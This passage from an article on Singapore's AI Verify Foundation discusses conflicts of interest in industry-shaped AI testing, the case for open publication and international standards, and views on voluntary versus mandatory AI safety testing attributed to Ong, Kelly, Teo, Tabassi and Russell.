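This structure creates two conflicts of interest. IMDA both regulates parts of the digital industry and promotes it, so it has a reason to prefer tests that companies can easily adopt. Google and Microsoft sell AI systems that others may test with the Foundation's methods. Both were original premier members and were among the companies consulted on the 2026 kit for testing agents. A company in that position could favour tests that its own products pass.

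The argument for the arrangement is that nobody can test these systems well without industry's help. AI Verify needs the model file, which only its owner can provide, and the pilot depended on companies letting outsiders examine their applications. According to the Foundation's summary of her remarks, Denise Wong, who is responsible for AI governance policy at IMDA, argued in May 2026 that assurance "cannot be built in isolation" and takes cooperation among testers, researchers, policymakers and the companies that use AI.

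Industry's help is clearly necessary, but companies could give it as advisers, so this need doesn't justify letting them vote on the direction of the tests. Open publication is a better safeguard. The Foundation releases its code under a licence that lets anyone inspect and change it, so outside researchers can look for tests that are too lenient. Singapore has also proposed an international standard for testing generative AI that draws on AI Verify and the sandbox, according to EnterpriseSG's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts*. If the proposal goes forward, experts from other countries will review the methods.

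Better governance would not solve the technical problem, though. Elham Tabassi, a specialist in AI standards, told Computer Weekly in May 2026 that "the evaluation basis is thin", meaning that current AI tests do not provide deep or reliable enough evidence.

### Ong's views on voluntary testing

Ong's clearest known statement on AI safety is from ATxAI 2024, where she moderated a panel with the heads of the American and Japanese AI safety institutes and researchers from Singapore, China and Finland. An audience member asked whether voluntary benchmarks could deter bad actors. Elizabeth Kelly, the American director, replied that companies had largely followed her institute's guidance even though it was not legally binding. Ong closed the session by saying that AI governance goes beyond legislation, and that voluntary commitment is just as important and effective in driving innovation in AI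 safety. Her closing remarks are paraphrased here from the Foundation's own paraphrase, which it published with a recording of the panel.

Neither answer fully addresses the question, which was about bad actors, not companies that cooperate with a safety institute. Ong's position does fit the programmes she has worked on. AI Verify, Project Moonshot and the sandbox are all voluntary, and a voluntary scheme can start before lawmakers agree on what to require.

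Its weakness is that many companies may not take part. Three years after AI Verify was released, Teo said that "AI applications are being used on us without having been properly tested", and called this a serious gap. She hoped that industry would begin with "soft" standards that could later become formal ones. In the same Computer Weekly report, the computer scientist Stuart Russell took a stricter view, arguing that AI developers should have to provide evidence that their systems are safe enough to use, as in medicine, aviation and nuclear power.
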